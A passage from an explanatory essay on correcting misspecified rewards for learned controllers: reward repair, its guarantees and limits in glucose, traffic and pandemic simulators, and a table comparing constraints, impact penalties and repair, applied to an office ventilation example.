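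Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the trained controller stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the answers are error-free and based on a particular measure of regret, and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. The result guarantees only this minimum, and better policies may remain undiscovered. In a small example, the repaired reward correctly ranks the new controller above the reference policy, so no further answer contradicts that reward, and the controller never tries the best option.

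A repaired reward can also fail under longer training. In the glucose simulator, the true reward eventually fell when a new controller trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair process had. Longer training on the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards gave equal or better results. The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair. An adaptive controller has no such stopping point, so its owners would have to keep collecting comparisons for as long as it learned, and the condition on speed applies to them too.

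### What people must know beforehand

| Remedy | Knowledge it needs in advance | An attribute that nobody named |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The attribute, a way to measure it and an acceptable level | Unprotected |
| Impact penalty | A safe baseline, a measure of change and a penalty size | Protected if the measure registers the change |
| Scoring the most sensitive attributes | How much each attribute matters now, and how fast the controller acts | Can fall until somebody notices |
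| Reward repair | A mostly correct reward, a reference policy and many comparisons | Covered if people notice it and the controller's inputs reveal it |

Reward repair requires the least understanding of what has gone wrong. In the pandemic simulator, the written reward omitted political cost, and the correction reduced the damage even though nobody told the learner about that cost. The office could benefit in the same way without an air sensor. If occupants prefer the days with fresh air, g can penalize closing the supply, an action the controller already records.

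The carbon monoxide leak needs a different remedy. Occupants cannot smell the gas, so their comparisons would not reflect it. An impact penalty with inaction as its baseline would favour leaving the extractor fan off, because the leak would happen even if the controller did nothing, whereas running the fan would count as a change. A detector wired to switch on the fan would work whatever the controller had learned, but only if someone had anticipated carbon monoxide and bought a detector.
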